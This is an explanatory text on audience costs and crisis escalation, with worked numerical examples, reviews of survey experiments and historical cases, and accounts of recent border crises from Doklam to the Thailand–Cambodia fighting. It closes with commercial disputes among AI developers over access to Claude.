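In the earlier dispute over an object worth 10, each rival expects −15 from a war and 0 from giving the object up. Suppose A's audience cost rises by 5 for every week of confrontation and B's by 3.

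| Weeks of confrontation | A's result from backing down | B's result from backing down | Either side's result from war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| 2 | −10 | −6 | −15 |
| 4 | −20 | −12 | −15 |
| 6 | −30 | −18 | −15 |

By the fourth week A would rather fight than retreat, while B would still rather retreat. If B can foresee this, it should give up the object on the first day, before it faces any audience cost. A is no stronger than B and wants the object no more, so it wins only because its public punishes retreat faster.

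If the leaders are unsure of each other, the same costs can lead them into war. B may think that A's public is indifferent and hold out, hoping A will soon give way, while A makes the same mistake about B. After six weeks, both would rather fight than give up an object that either would have conceded at the start. Leaders in the model cannot divide the object or agree on a joint statement, either of which might prevent war in a real crisis.

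Audience costs also make threats more believable. A weak leader, for example, might have too much to lose in a war to ever fight over this object. If he threatens in public and his rival yields, he gains 10. If the rival is still resisting in the fourth week and he retreats, he loses 20. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile only if he thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to yield. If he could retreat without a penalty, he would bluff at any odds. Because of the penalty, weak leaders make fewer public threats, and a rival has more reason to take such threats seriously.

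Fearon expected elected leaders to benefit most, because voters can remove them. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) summarises his predictions that democracies should win more crises and need fewer steps to show their resolve, but that war should also be more likely when a democracy confronts an authoritarian state. Later research found less difference between the two kinds of government. A dictator also faces audience costs if his colleagues can punish him and foreigners can see that they might. In data on past disputes, democracies were no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies.

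A more important qualification for minor disputes is that, in some later versions of the model, a state that generates audience costs easily can do worse in a crisis when the prize is small compared with the cost of attacking.

### Asking the public

Tomz (2007) provided the first direct evidence in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, using experiments within opinion surveys. American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so the difference in approval between the groups measured the audience cost. Respondents disapproved more of the president who had made the empty threat, and the penalty was larger the further he had escalated before backing down. Asked why, they tended to mention his inconsistency,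 lost credibility and incompetence.

Whether a leader fights depends partly on how the penalty for retreating compares with what he would lose by going to war. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager criticised Tomz for leaving out that comparison, and reported two large experiments on representative samples that measured the president's approval after every outcome, including war.

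Kertzer and Brutger's *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) separated two reasons people may disapprove of a leader who backs down. They may dislike his inconsistency, or they may dislike his having threatened force at all, which the paper called a belligerence cost. To tell these apart, an experiment needs a third version of the story, in which the president carries out his threat. In an invented example, 60 per cent approve of a president who stays out, 50 per cent of one who threatens and fights, and 35 per cent of one who threatens and retreats. Tomz's comparison, between staying out and retreating, would give an audience cost of 25 points. The president loses 10 of those points by making the threat, whatever he does next, so only the other 15 give him a reason to carry it out.

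Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency. Hawkish citizens worry that inconsistency will damage their country's reputation, while dovish ones worry just as much about the damage from belligerence. A leader whose supporters are mostly doves may therefore lose support by making a threat, without doing much to convince his rival.

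If the public simply valued consistency, it would also punish a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Levy and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* and found such a penalty, but a larger one for backing out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, repeated the experiment on people surveyed in July and August 2021 and found only the penalty for backing out. This suggests that respondents object to retreat in particular, although one failed replication is weak evidence.

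The public punishes a leader less for backing down if he can explain why. In a 2012 study, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz used a design like Tomz's but let the president point to new information that made backing down prudent. They reported in an earlier version, which Snyder and Borghard quote, that when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis, "audience costs shrink dramatically". Part of the penalty in Tomz's experiment was therefore for retreating without a good reason.

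Most of this research used American respondents. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) ran the audience-cost experiment and three others in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, after registering their plans. They found that the results generalised well across countries. The supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports an estimated effect of −0.87 points on the survey's scale among 2,004 respondents in Brazil. That is almost eleven times the standard error of 0.08, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

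The replications make it hard to argue that the effect is peculiar to the United States. But like the original, they put the broken threat directly in front of respondents, whereas news coverage of a real crisis may bury it. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) adds that people dislike inconsistent politicians on any subject. Respondents might give the same answer about a broken promise on taxes, in which case the experiments reveal little about national reputation. The experiments also measure disapproval of an imaginary president, which may not lead people to vote against a real one.

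### Looking for real crises

Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945 for evidence that the public punishes leaders for backing down from threats. The clearest proof would be a public that opposed using force but still punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. They found no clear case. Where voters did punish a retreat, they had usually favoured a hard line before the leader threatened anything, so they may have been objecting to the policy rather than to the broken threat.

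To give the theory a fair chance, they chose cases it ought to explain easily, such as the Suez crisis of 1956, which included a clear ultimatum. They concluded that in the Suez crisis a democratic leader backed down and his public did not punish him. In the Iran hostage crisis, which began in 1979, the public did punish the American president. Before the Sino-Indian war of 1962, democratic India made a threat and authoritarian China stood firm.

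They give several reasons why audience costs matter so little. One is that leaders rarely make threats that leave them no way out. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied twentieth-century crises in the 1970s, found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be or when they would follow. Clear ultimatums almost always came from governments that had already decided to fight, such as Austria-Hungary's in July 1914.

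The public may also care about national honour whether or not its leader has made a threat. A leader who ignores a challenge can look weak without having broken his word, and Snyder and Borghard quote the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that "with chicken it takes two not to play". They add that the government receiving a threat must notice the pressure the other leader faces at home. Jervis's work suggests that it often will not, because governments tend to see a rival as more united than it is.

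During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, the British prime minister published his diplomatic correspondence, which seemed to leave him no room to compromise. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz treated this as an example of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard reply that the public and several ministers were demanding firmness before he published anything. He had less freedom than he wanted, but his threat resulted from that pressure and probably didn't cause it.

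In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg similarly found no evidence of audience costs in about a dozen crises between great powers, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Audience cost*.

Schultz had already replied to such findings. If leaders fear the penalty for backing down, they will avoid threats they might have to abandon, so historians will seldom see the penalty imposed. The bluffing leader in the earlier example stood to gain 10 or lose 20, and needed a better than two-thirds chance that his rival would yield. If the penalty were 90, he would need a chance above nine in ten. Larger audience costs therefore leave fewer empty threats to study, and those that remain come disproportionately from leaders who expected to get away with them.

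This makes audience costs very hard to measure, but it is not a complete defense of the theory. If leaders never risked punishment, their threats would carry no information. Some leaders do misjudge their rivals and back down, and researchers can see what happens to them. Snyder and Borghard cite a test from 2000 in which audience costs did not seem to add to the punishment of democratic leaders who backed down. They also found too few crises to support the theory in which the other side gave way because of how the threatening leader's voters might react. Historians could find that reasoning in the other side's papers even if no leader was ever punished.

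The surveys and the histories can be reconciled. People probably think less of a leader who makes an empty threat, and leaders know it, so they word their threats loosely and prepare excuses. The risk of disapproval therefore affects how governments speak in a crisis more often than it decides who wins. Few leaders would let matters reach the sixth week in the table above.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco point out in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that a country may accept a large audience cost today if it expects the peace that follows to last, but not if it expects another dispute soon. Backing down is therefore hardest for rivals, who have the most reason to expect another dispute.

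### How many disputes become wars

Case studies cannot show how often disputes escalate, so researchers mostly measure this with the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, which list occasions since 1816 on which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. These can be as minor as the seizure of a fishing boat or as serious as an invasion. A dispute counts as a war if the fighting kills at least 1,000 soldiers. Roughly one dispute in twenty reaches that threshold, though the share varies with the version of the data.

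In a related list of confrontations, definitions decide which conflicts are included and which side is recorded as acting first. In *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, a guide for his students, the political scientist Steven Miller lists more than seventy wars but leaves out the two world wars as untypical. The fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 passes the threshold only because the count includes small incidents before the main battle. Miller also records which side first threatened, displayed or used force, without assigning blame. By that rule, Britain and France made the first move in the confrontation that became the Second World War, because they threatened Germany on Poland's behalf.

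His data include a quarrel only once somebody threatens or uses force. He dates the confrontation that led to the Franco-Prussian War from 6 July 1870, the day of Gramont's speech, and the Falklands confrontation from 31 March 1982, twelve days after the scrap workers landed on South Georgia. Governments settle many quarrels before that point, so the share of all minor disputes that end in war must be much lower than one in twenty, though nobody has counted the quarrels settled early.

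The data are also poorly suited to some questions. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, whose 2010 review Snyder and Borghard cite, found that several statistical studies of audience costs relied on datasets in which a large proportion of the disputes contained no relevant threat. When a navy chases away a trawler, for example, it has not staked its government's reputation.

### Territory, rivalry and repeated crises

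The one-in-twenty average hides large differences. In *The War Puzzle* (1993), the political scientist John Vasquez argued that most wars between states of similar strength follow a series of steps, which researchers call the "steps to war" explanation. Two neighbours dispute territory, and each tries to strengthen its position by finding allies, buying weapons and making threats. These moves frighten the other side, strengthen hard-liners in both countries and lead to another crisis, in which each government is less willing to compromise.

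The data support several parts of it. Disputes over territory tend to be more hostile than others, partly because land may contain valuable resources and partly because people attach pride and honour to it. Dreyer (2008), reviewing this research in *The Dynamics of International Rivalry*, notes that a small number of rival pairs account for a large percentage of all militarised disputes, crises and wars.

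Dreyer collected data on 173 pairs of rivals between 1816 and 2000 and recorded when they disputed territory, rank, ideology, or religious and ethnic identity. Some rivals began with one issue and added more because each government had come to see the other as an enemy. Rivals with more issues in dispute were more likely to clash militarily. Dreyer attributes this to higher stakes, which make each side willing to bear more to win.

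A minor dispute can become serious in this way because its object, though still worth 10, now stands for several other quarrels. However, the figures do not establish that the issues cause the clashes. A clash can itself create grievances, such as prisoners or a lost village, and deep hostility between two countries may produce both issues and clashes.

Repeated crises raise a similar problem. Suppose every dispute has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a war, whatever came before. Two rivals who have ten disputes then have about a 40 per cent chance of fighting at least one war, although the tenth dispute is no more dangerous than the first. To show that crises make later ones more dangerous, researchers have to find that the risk of war rises from one crisis to the next. Michael Colaresi and William Thompson reported in 2002 that crises between rivals were more likely to escalate if the same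 two states had already been through others. The disputes of 1905 to 1914 fit that result, but Fashoda does not. States with the hardest quarrels will also have the most crises, so part of the pattern may reflect the quarrel rather than anything leaders learned from earlier crises.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember the disputes that escalated. Jenkins's ear is famous because of the war, while the hundreds of other captains who lost cargoes to coastguards are little known. Miller notes that a disproportionate share of theories about war comes from the First World War, although few wars resemble it.

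Suppose 50 of 1,000 disputes became wars, and historians write books about 40 of those wars and 40 of the 950 peaceful disputes. Half the disputes in the books will have ended in war. Suppose also that a message arrived late in 60 per cent of the disputes that became wars. To judge whether slow communication mattered, someone must also count late messages in the peaceful disputes. If the figure there is also 60 per cent, delay made no difference. If it is 30 per cent, late messages were twice as common in the disputes that became wars.

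| | Became a war | Ended without one | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message arrived late | 30 | 285 | 9.5% |
| No message arrived late | 20 | 665 | 2.9% |

Disputes with a late message would then be three times as likely to end in war as those without one, yet nine in ten would still end peacefully. A historian could not learn either fact by studying only 1812.

### What a face-saving formula needs

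A face-saving formula lowers the penalty for retreat but does not have to eliminate it. In the earlier example, both leaders preferred war to an even split because accepting less than 60 of the 110 carried a penalty of 25. If a formula reduced the penalty below 20, both would prefer the split.

Citing new facts is the way of backing down with the best experimental support. A leader can say that his threat was right when he made it but that circumstances have changed. Snyder and Borghard give the example of the Reagan administration, which dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. The facts need not be very convincing. In 1812 British ministers justified backing down by citing a French decree they thought was a trick. But someone has to supply the facts, and the leader's opponents at home must not be able to disprove them quickly.

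When both sides make concessions, each leader can point to what the other gave up. The Moroccan bargain of 1911 allowed this, but politicians in both countries still attacked it. Survey experiments on compromise suggest that leaders do better if they propose the terms themselves, although audiences differ by ideology. If so, two governments that have privately settled on terms may still need to agree on who announces what.

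A leader can also defer to a third party. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, could present his retreat over Suez as deference to the American president. A plebiscite can serve the same purpose, because a government that accepts the result is following a rule and not obviously giving way to its rival. The public must respect the third party, and the third party's wording must rest on a real agreement. The mediators of 1853 had that respect, but the parties had not really agreed.

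A private threat creates no audience cost, because the public never hears about it. Leaders can make the threat, learn from the answer and drop it, which also makes bluffing easier. Private talks also let leaders trade concessions they couldn't defend openly, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Turkey. But secrecy can mislead later governments. Americans who knew only the public half of the 1962 settlement had reason to think that firmness alone had produced it.

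A leader's threat to fight is less credible if his rival expects him to find an excuse for backing down. Deliberately vague threats have this drawback from the start. Leaders who want both credibility and a way out can make the demand clear but leave open how the other side meets it, as Britain did in the *Trent* affair by insisting on the envoys' release while suggesting that Wilkes had acted without instructions.

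Most face-saving formulas also work only if the opponent cooperates. The side that gets its way has to accept the other side's account of events, or at least not contradict it in public. If it boasts of victory, it raises the penalty for backing down, which the formula was supposed to lower. A leader who has not yet carried out his side of the bargain may then decide not to because the penalty is too high.

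## 2017 to 2025: border clashes and unanswered calls

By 2017 a head of government could phone almost any other within minutes, and many officers on disputed borders had direct lines to the other side. Yet in five disputes between 2017 and 2025, rivals explained themselves days late, refused calls, kept fighting after their generals had agreed to a truce, or published conversations meant to stay private. Slow transmission, which had mattered so much in 1812, caused none of these failures.

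### Doklam, 2017

Doklam is a Himalayan plateau near the point where Bhutan, China and India meet, and both Bhutan and China claim it. In June 2017 Chinese army engineers began extending a road south across the plateau. Bhutan objected, and on 18 June Indian soldiers crossed from the neighbouring state of Sikkim and blocked the work. India had no claim of its own to the land, so China called the crossing an invasion.

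A few kilometres of mountain road mattered little in themselves, but they led towards a ridge above the Siliguri corridor. This strip of land, about 20 kilometres wide at its narrowest, joins north-eastern India to the rest of the country. Indian leaders feared that China might use the ridge to threaten the corridor in a later war.

The soldiers faced each other for ten weeks without firing. China said publicly that it would not negotiate until the Indian soldiers left, but diplomats from both countries talked privately. President Xi Jinping was due to host the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, at a summit in early September, so both governments had a reason to end the standoff before then.

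On 28 August India and China issued separate statements. India's foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to disengage. China's said that the Indian soldiers had withdrawn and that Chinese troops would keep patrolling. It added that China would make adjustments on the ground but did not promise to stop building the road, though work at that spot did stop. India could tell its public that it had blocked the road, and China could tell its own that the intruders had left. Neither government seriously challenged the other's version. The territorial claims remained unsettled, and China later built on other disputed land nearby.

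### Galwan, 2020

India and China have never agreed on where the line between their forces runs in the western Himalayas. To keep patrols from starting a war, they agreed in 1996 that neither side would open fire or use explosives within two kilometres of the line. When soldiers met on ground both sides claimed, they shoved each other and threw stones instead of shooting.

In the spring of 2020 both armies moved more troops to the area, and on 6 June their generals agreed to pull back. On the night of 15 June an Indian colonel and his men went to check whether Chinese soldiers had removed a post in the Galwan valley. The two sides fought for hours with clubs, stones and iron bars. Twenty Indian soldiers died, some from falls or exposure, and China later acknowledged that four of its soldiers had died. W. W. Norton's *Why Are There Wars?*, a textbook chapter, cites the clash as an example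 of a territorial dispute that could lead to war.

India's foreign minister said afterwards that the Indian soldiers had been carrying firearms but had followed the long-standing practice of not using them. The rule held during the worst violence on the line in decades. It probably prevented a gun battle and perhaps the use of artillery, but a fight on a steep riverbank in the dark was still dangerous. Unlike the American and Soviet navies, which accepted each other's right to be on the high seas, each army at Galwan thought the other was trespassing, and a rule about weapons did not settle that disagreement. Indian newspapers soon reported that commanders could authorise firearms in extraordinary circumstances, and in September soldiers fired warning shots on the line for the first time in 45 years.

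Both governments kept public anger down. Modi said that nobody had entered Indian territory, though his opponents asked where the soldiers had died in that case. China did not publish its losses for eight months. In July senior representatives talked by telephone and again issued separate statements. India's statement included a promise not to change the situation on the ground unilaterally, which China's omitted. China's also said it was clear who had been right at Galwan. The troops there moved apart, but the two countries did not agree on patrols at the last disputed points until October 2024.

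### A missile fired by mistake, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistani radar detected it at 6:43 p.m. local time, and it crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. It had flown 124 kilometres inside Pakistan in under four minutes, at a height airliners were also using, according to Dawn's *Indian missile flew over 100km inside Pakistan* (2022). It damaged some buildings but hurt nobody.

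A telephone call could have helped Pakistan decide what the missile meant in the hours after it landed, though a call could hardly have reached the right Pakistani officer before then. India said nothing that night or the next day. Pakistan's military described the intrusion to reporters on 10 March, and India admitted the mistake on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed sources who said India did not use the hotline between senior army commanders. Air force officers were busy shutting down the missile systems to prevent another launch. Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) notes that the two countries had several hotlines and both failed to use them.

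A 1991 agreement with Pakistan also required India to investigate promptly if one of its aircraft or missiles strayed across the border, and to tell Pakistan's air force the result "without delay". Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, compares the 48-hour delay with a 2005 agreement to give notice of missile tests, but that agreement fits the case less closely because it covers planned tests of ballistic missiles. In War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, the political scientist Christopher Clary suggests that India may have hoped Pakistan would not notice, or may not have known where the missile had gone. India's defence minister told parliament only that "it was later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, and did not say how much later (Rediff, 2022).

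India's incomplete information did not justify its silence. An officer could have told Pakistan within minutes that India had lost control of a missile, that it was not an attack and that details would follow. The message would have been embarrassing and might have got some details wrong, but India's eventual explanation was wrong too. That August an inquiry blamed three officers for departing from procedure, and the government dismissed them, according to TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan*.

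Accounts differ on how close Pakistan came to hitting back. Bloomberg's sources said it had prepared to launch a similar missile but stopped because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. The sources were anonymous, and Pakistan gained from appearing both dangerous and restrained. At a briefing, its military spokesman called the missile "certainly unarmed". Dawn (2022) reported that he also said nothing sensitive was where it fell and that Pakistan would wait for an explanation. A year later, a lawyer for the Indian government told a court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He was defending the dismissal of one of the officers, so he had reason to make the mistake sound grave.

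The calm of that spring helped. A ceasefire in the disputed region of Kashmir had held for a year, and Pakistan was focused on Afghanistan and India on China. Clary compares the misfire with the crisis of February 2019, when the two air forces had just bombed each other's territory and India was reportedly threatening missile strikes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident is twenty times as likely as an ordered attack to involve a single unarmed missile that hits nothing important. Officers who began with a 10 per cent suspicion of an attack would lower it to under 1 per cent, while those who began at 90 per cent, as they might in a crisis, would still put it at about 31 per cent.

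Pakistan may also have misjudged the launch site. Its officers placed the launch near Sirsa, while Bloomberg's Indian sources said the missile came from Ambala, much further north-east. The National Interest's *Lucky Break* cites a researcher who worried that such tracking errors could have made the outcome worse.

By March 2024 India and Pakistan had still not agreed to notify each other of cruise missile tests. According to the Stimson Center article, India corrected its own procedures but saw a new agreement as a concession to Pakistan's criticism. The accident had done too little damage to change India's view.

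### The balloon, 2023

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted over Alaska and Canada and then across the United States. People in Montana saw it on 1 February, and the US government confirmed the next day that it was tracking a surveillance balloon. China said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course, and expressed regret. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing just before he was due to leave. An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February.

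Each government's account may have been partly true. American officials said the balloon carried antennas suited to collecting communications, which a weather balloon doesn't need. Some also told reporters that winds had probably pushed it off a course towards American islands in the Pacific. In June the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country. It could have been built for spying and still have crossed Montana by mistake. In that case, China would have had to admit to spying to explain honestly that the crossing was not a deliberate provocation.

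Soon after the shooting, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on an existing secure line. China declined. Its defence ministry said the United States had created the wrong atmosphere by using force. American officials thought the line was most useful when relations were bad, but the Chinese government treated a conversation as something the other side had to earn. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission controls China's military operations, and the defence minister had little say over them, so he could probably have told Austin little without instructions.

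American and Chinese diplomats kept talking, and Blinken visited Beijing in June. The refusal did less harm than it might have, because the balloon was already in the sea and neither side was preparing another step. But the public had seen the balloon before the governments settled on an explanation, and Blinken would have found it hard to travel to Beijing while Americans could see it overhead.

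### Thailand and Cambodia, 2025

Thailand and Cambodia share a border of about 800 kilometres, which French colonial surveyors mapped imprecisely. The two countries dispute several stretches, including the ground around some old temples. On 28 May 2025, Thai and Cambodian soldiers exchanged fire for about ten minutes, and a Cambodian soldier died. Each army said the other had fired first. Commanders met the next day, but both countries then reinforced the border. On 7 June, the Thai government gave its army control of the crossings.

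On 15 June the Thai prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, telephoned Hun Sen, an old friend of her family who had ruled Cambodia for decades. His son Hun Manet was now prime minister, but Hun Sen was president of the Senate and remained very powerful. She spoke to him as she would to an uncle, offered to arrange what he wanted, and said the Thai general commanding the disputed sector was on the other side. Hun Sen recorded the call, shared the recording with about 80 officials, and published it on 18 June.

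That evening the second-largest party in Paetongtarn's coalition left her government. The Constitutional Court suspended her on 1 July and removed her in August. The public punished her for being conciliatory in private and for criticising the army to a foreign leader. Researchers on audience costs have struggled to find real cases of leaders being punished, and this is one, but their theory concerns leaders who make threats and fail to carry them out, and she had made none.

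The leak also made the next private call less likely. In the worked example, an even split was worth 55 to each leader and a war 35. Suppose a leader can reach the split only by talking frankly, and would lose 25 if the other side published the conversation. Talking is worth the risk unless publication is more than 80 per cent likely. If publication would end her career, a loss of 100, the limit falls to 20 per cent. Anyone who replaced Paetongtarn had just seen Hun Sen publish a call, and had good reason to put the risk above 20 per cent.

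Landmines injured Thai patrols on 16 and 23 July. Thailand said the mines were new and that Cambodia had laid them, which Cambodia denied. Heavy fighting broke out on 24 July. Cambodian rockets hit Thai towns, Thai F-16s bombed Cambodian positions, and more than 200,000 people fled. Malaysia hosted talks, President Donald Trump warned that he would not conclude trade deals with countries at war, and the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on 28 July. On 26 October they signed an accord in Kuala Lumpur, with Trump and the Malaysian prime minister as witnesses. The two sides were to remove heavy weapons and clear mines, and Thailand was to release 18 Cambodian prisoners.

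Outside pressure gave both leaders an excuse to stop fighting, but it did not settle how they would judge the next explosion. On 10 November another mine injured Thai soldiers, and Thailand suspended the accord. Mines are an unusually bad basis for judging a rival's intentions because they can explode months or decades after they are laid. Even a recently laid mine might date from before the ceasefire. But Anutin Charnvirakul, who had become Thai prime minister in September after his party abandoned Paetongtarn, faced a public that saw each injury as a new attack.

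Fighting resumed on 7 December. Thailand bombed Cambodian positions the next day and seized hills and villages along the border. On 12 December Trump announced that both sides had agreed to stop, and called the explosion that injured the Thai soldiers an accident. Anutin, who had dissolved parliament that day and would soon face an election, replied that it was not an accident. The fighting continued until a second ceasefire on 27 December.

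The tests for a pretext give mixed results for Thailand. In December it launched an offensive that went far beyond what a complaint about mines called for, and it kept much of the ground it took. But the mines had injured people, and Cambodian rockets had killed civilians in July. Cambodia never admitted laying the mines, so nobody could tell whether an apology and compensation would have satisfied Thailand.

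### The ceasefire in 2026

The December ceasefire has held on land, but the two governments disagree about what it allows. Thai officials say the joint statement requires troops to stay where they are. Cambodia's information minister replied in August that the statement "is not a boundary treaty", according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Information Minister* (2026). Thailand holds most of the contested ground, so a freeze suits it and it has less reason to hurry a border survey. In November Hun Sen threatened to raise the dispute abroad more often unless Thailand began the survey, according to the news site The Thaiger (2026).

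Fifteen months after Hun Sen published the telephone call, Thailand's ambassador still listed the leak among his complaints at the United Nations, alongside the mines and rockets, according to Thai PBS World's *Thai envoy urges Cambodia to honour ceasefire, stop border provocations* (2026).

Thailand and Cambodia also dispute part of the Gulf of Thailand. In May 2026 Thailand withdrew from a 2001 agreement on how to negotiate the dispute, according to Chiang Rai Times' *Thailand-Cambodia Conflict* (2026), and Cambodia turned to a conciliation procedure under the UN law of the sea. The two sides agreed in October to lower tension there. 72news.ru's *Таиланд и Камбоджа договорились снизить напряженность в морском споре* (2026) puts the oil and gas under the contested seabed at about $300 billion. If that figure is roughly right, the maritime dispute is not minor, though in the dispute over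 temples and hills both countries have lost far more in trade and lives than the land is worth.

According to Sputnik's *Cambodia Plans $300Mln Arms Purchase in Case of Renewed Conflict With Thailand* (2026), Hun Sen said on 4 December that he was arranging $300 million of weapons purchases for a "worst-case scenario", and defended this by noting that Thailand was buying arms too. Thai planners can justify their own purchases by pointing to Cambodia's.

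### Who answered, and who could decide

| Dispute | Who could speak for each side | Was the channel answered? | Did talks stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doklam | National governments, with firm control of their troops | Yes, throughout | Yes; each side published its own version of the result |
| Galwan | Generals agreed terms, but men on the spot had to carry them out | Yes, but the fight came between rounds of talks | Mostly |
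| Missile | India's government, which took two days to speak | The hotline was reportedly silent | Pakistan went public first |
| Balloon | Diplomats could speak; China's defence minister had little authority | China declined the defence call | No; the public saw the balloon |
| Thailand and Cambodia | Paetongtarn did not control her army; Hun Sen held power without being prime minister | Yes, by Hun Sen himself | No; Hun Sen published the call |

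Hun Sen's decision to take Paetongtarn's call and use it against her was more dangerous than China's refusal of Austin's call, which led to nothing further. Paetongtarn could not have promised much, because the general she complained about commanded the troops at the border. A rival who knows that a leader does not control her army has less reason to rely on her promises, even if he believes she means them.

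The 1963 hotline connected two leaders who could give orders to their own forces. Where leaders lack that control, a direct line between opposing commanders may help more, provided the commanders are allowed to admit a mistake before their governments finish investigating it. But contact between commanders did not prevent the fighting at Galwan, where soldiers clashed after their generals had agreed to withdraw.

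The table does not show that the leak caused the war of 2025. Thailand and Cambodia were the only pair to fight a war, but they were also the only pair without nuclear weapons. India, China, Pakistan and the United States all had reason to stop early, whether or not their calls were answered. The Thai and Cambodian armies were already reinforcing the border before Paetongtarn called, and they had fought over some of the same ground between 2008 and 2011 without any leaked conversation.

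## 2025 to 2026: disputes between AI developers

Companies usually have a court that can force them to settle a dispute, whereas Thailand and Cambodia had none that could make either of them pay for a mine or leave a hill. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American AI developers that compete for the same customers, engineers and computing power, and like rival states they expect to go on competing. They also sell access to their models, sometimes to each other, under contracts that a judge can enforce.

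### How companies differ from states

The sociologist Max Weber linked the power of a state to its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite that definition but note that companies have sometimes had their own forces. The British East India Company, for example, had a private army and collected taxes by the 19th century. Some scholars now describe large technology companies as a new kind of geopolitical actor, while others doubt that these companies will replace states, because they do not necessarily want political power. That debate is about companies and governments, but when two American AI developers quarrel, neither has an army and both must obey the same courts.

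For companies, courts weaken the commitment problem, one of Fearon's reasons why states fight instead of settling. If a company breaks a promise not to copy another's model, the other can sue. But lawsuits take years and require proof, and a company that sells access to a model cannot easily see what customers do with the model's answers.

Competition law makes some settlements harder. Rivals cannot legally fix prices or divide up customers, and a joint decision to stop supplying a third company can also be illegal, although a company acting alone can usually choose its customers. Executives of competing developers therefore have to be careful about discussing future products or whom they will supply, even when a frank conversation might clear up a misunderstanding. A supplier and its customer can talk more freely because they have to discuss terms to do business.

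Engineers who change employers take knowledge with them, so AI developers probably know more about each other than many rival governments do. These moves also create grievances. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this.

Disputes between companies can escalate in all four ways, though some matter less than they do for states. Misperception is still likely, because a developer has to guess what a rival is doing with its model. Pretexts are easy to find, since most developers have terms of service that a competitor may have broken. Messages arrive immediately, but journalists and rivals can still distort them. Backing down usually hurts a company less than it hurts a government, because customers mostly want the service to continue and the company can present its retreat as a new contract.

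### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf made a coding tool that used AI models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. In early June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to two Claude models. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. It had also not received direct access to the newer Claude 4 models when they launched in May, although The American Bazaar (2025) reported that competing tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it.

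Anthropic said at first that it had cut Windsurf's access to Claude to save capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, had wanted to pay for full capacity, but Anthropic refused, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. The main reason, which soon came out, was that OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI and also mentioned limited computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

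Mohan's offer could not have solved the problem, because Anthropic's main objection was to the expected buyer, OpenAI. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan, and Cognition, another AI company, bought what remained of Windsurf. Windsurf regained direct access to Claude.

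That outcome supports Kaplan's explanation. If the shortage of computing power had been the main reason, a change of buyer would not have ended the dispute within six weeks, though Anthropic was also adding capacity at the time. Anthropic had read OpenAI's intentions correctly, but it cut off a customer because of a planned purchase before it knew whether OpenAI would complete it, and OpenAI never did.

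### OpenAI's access to Claude, August 2025

On 1 August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, Anthropic confirmed that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch, in "direct violation" of its terms of service. OpenAI replied that it had used its access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

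Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have disagreed mainly about why OpenAI tested Claude. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and dangerous requests, including some about self-harm. Anthropic's terms prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing products. A developer that learns from a comparison where a rival's model is safer can also learn where it is better at programming, so the same test can be both permitted benchmarking and prohibited product development.

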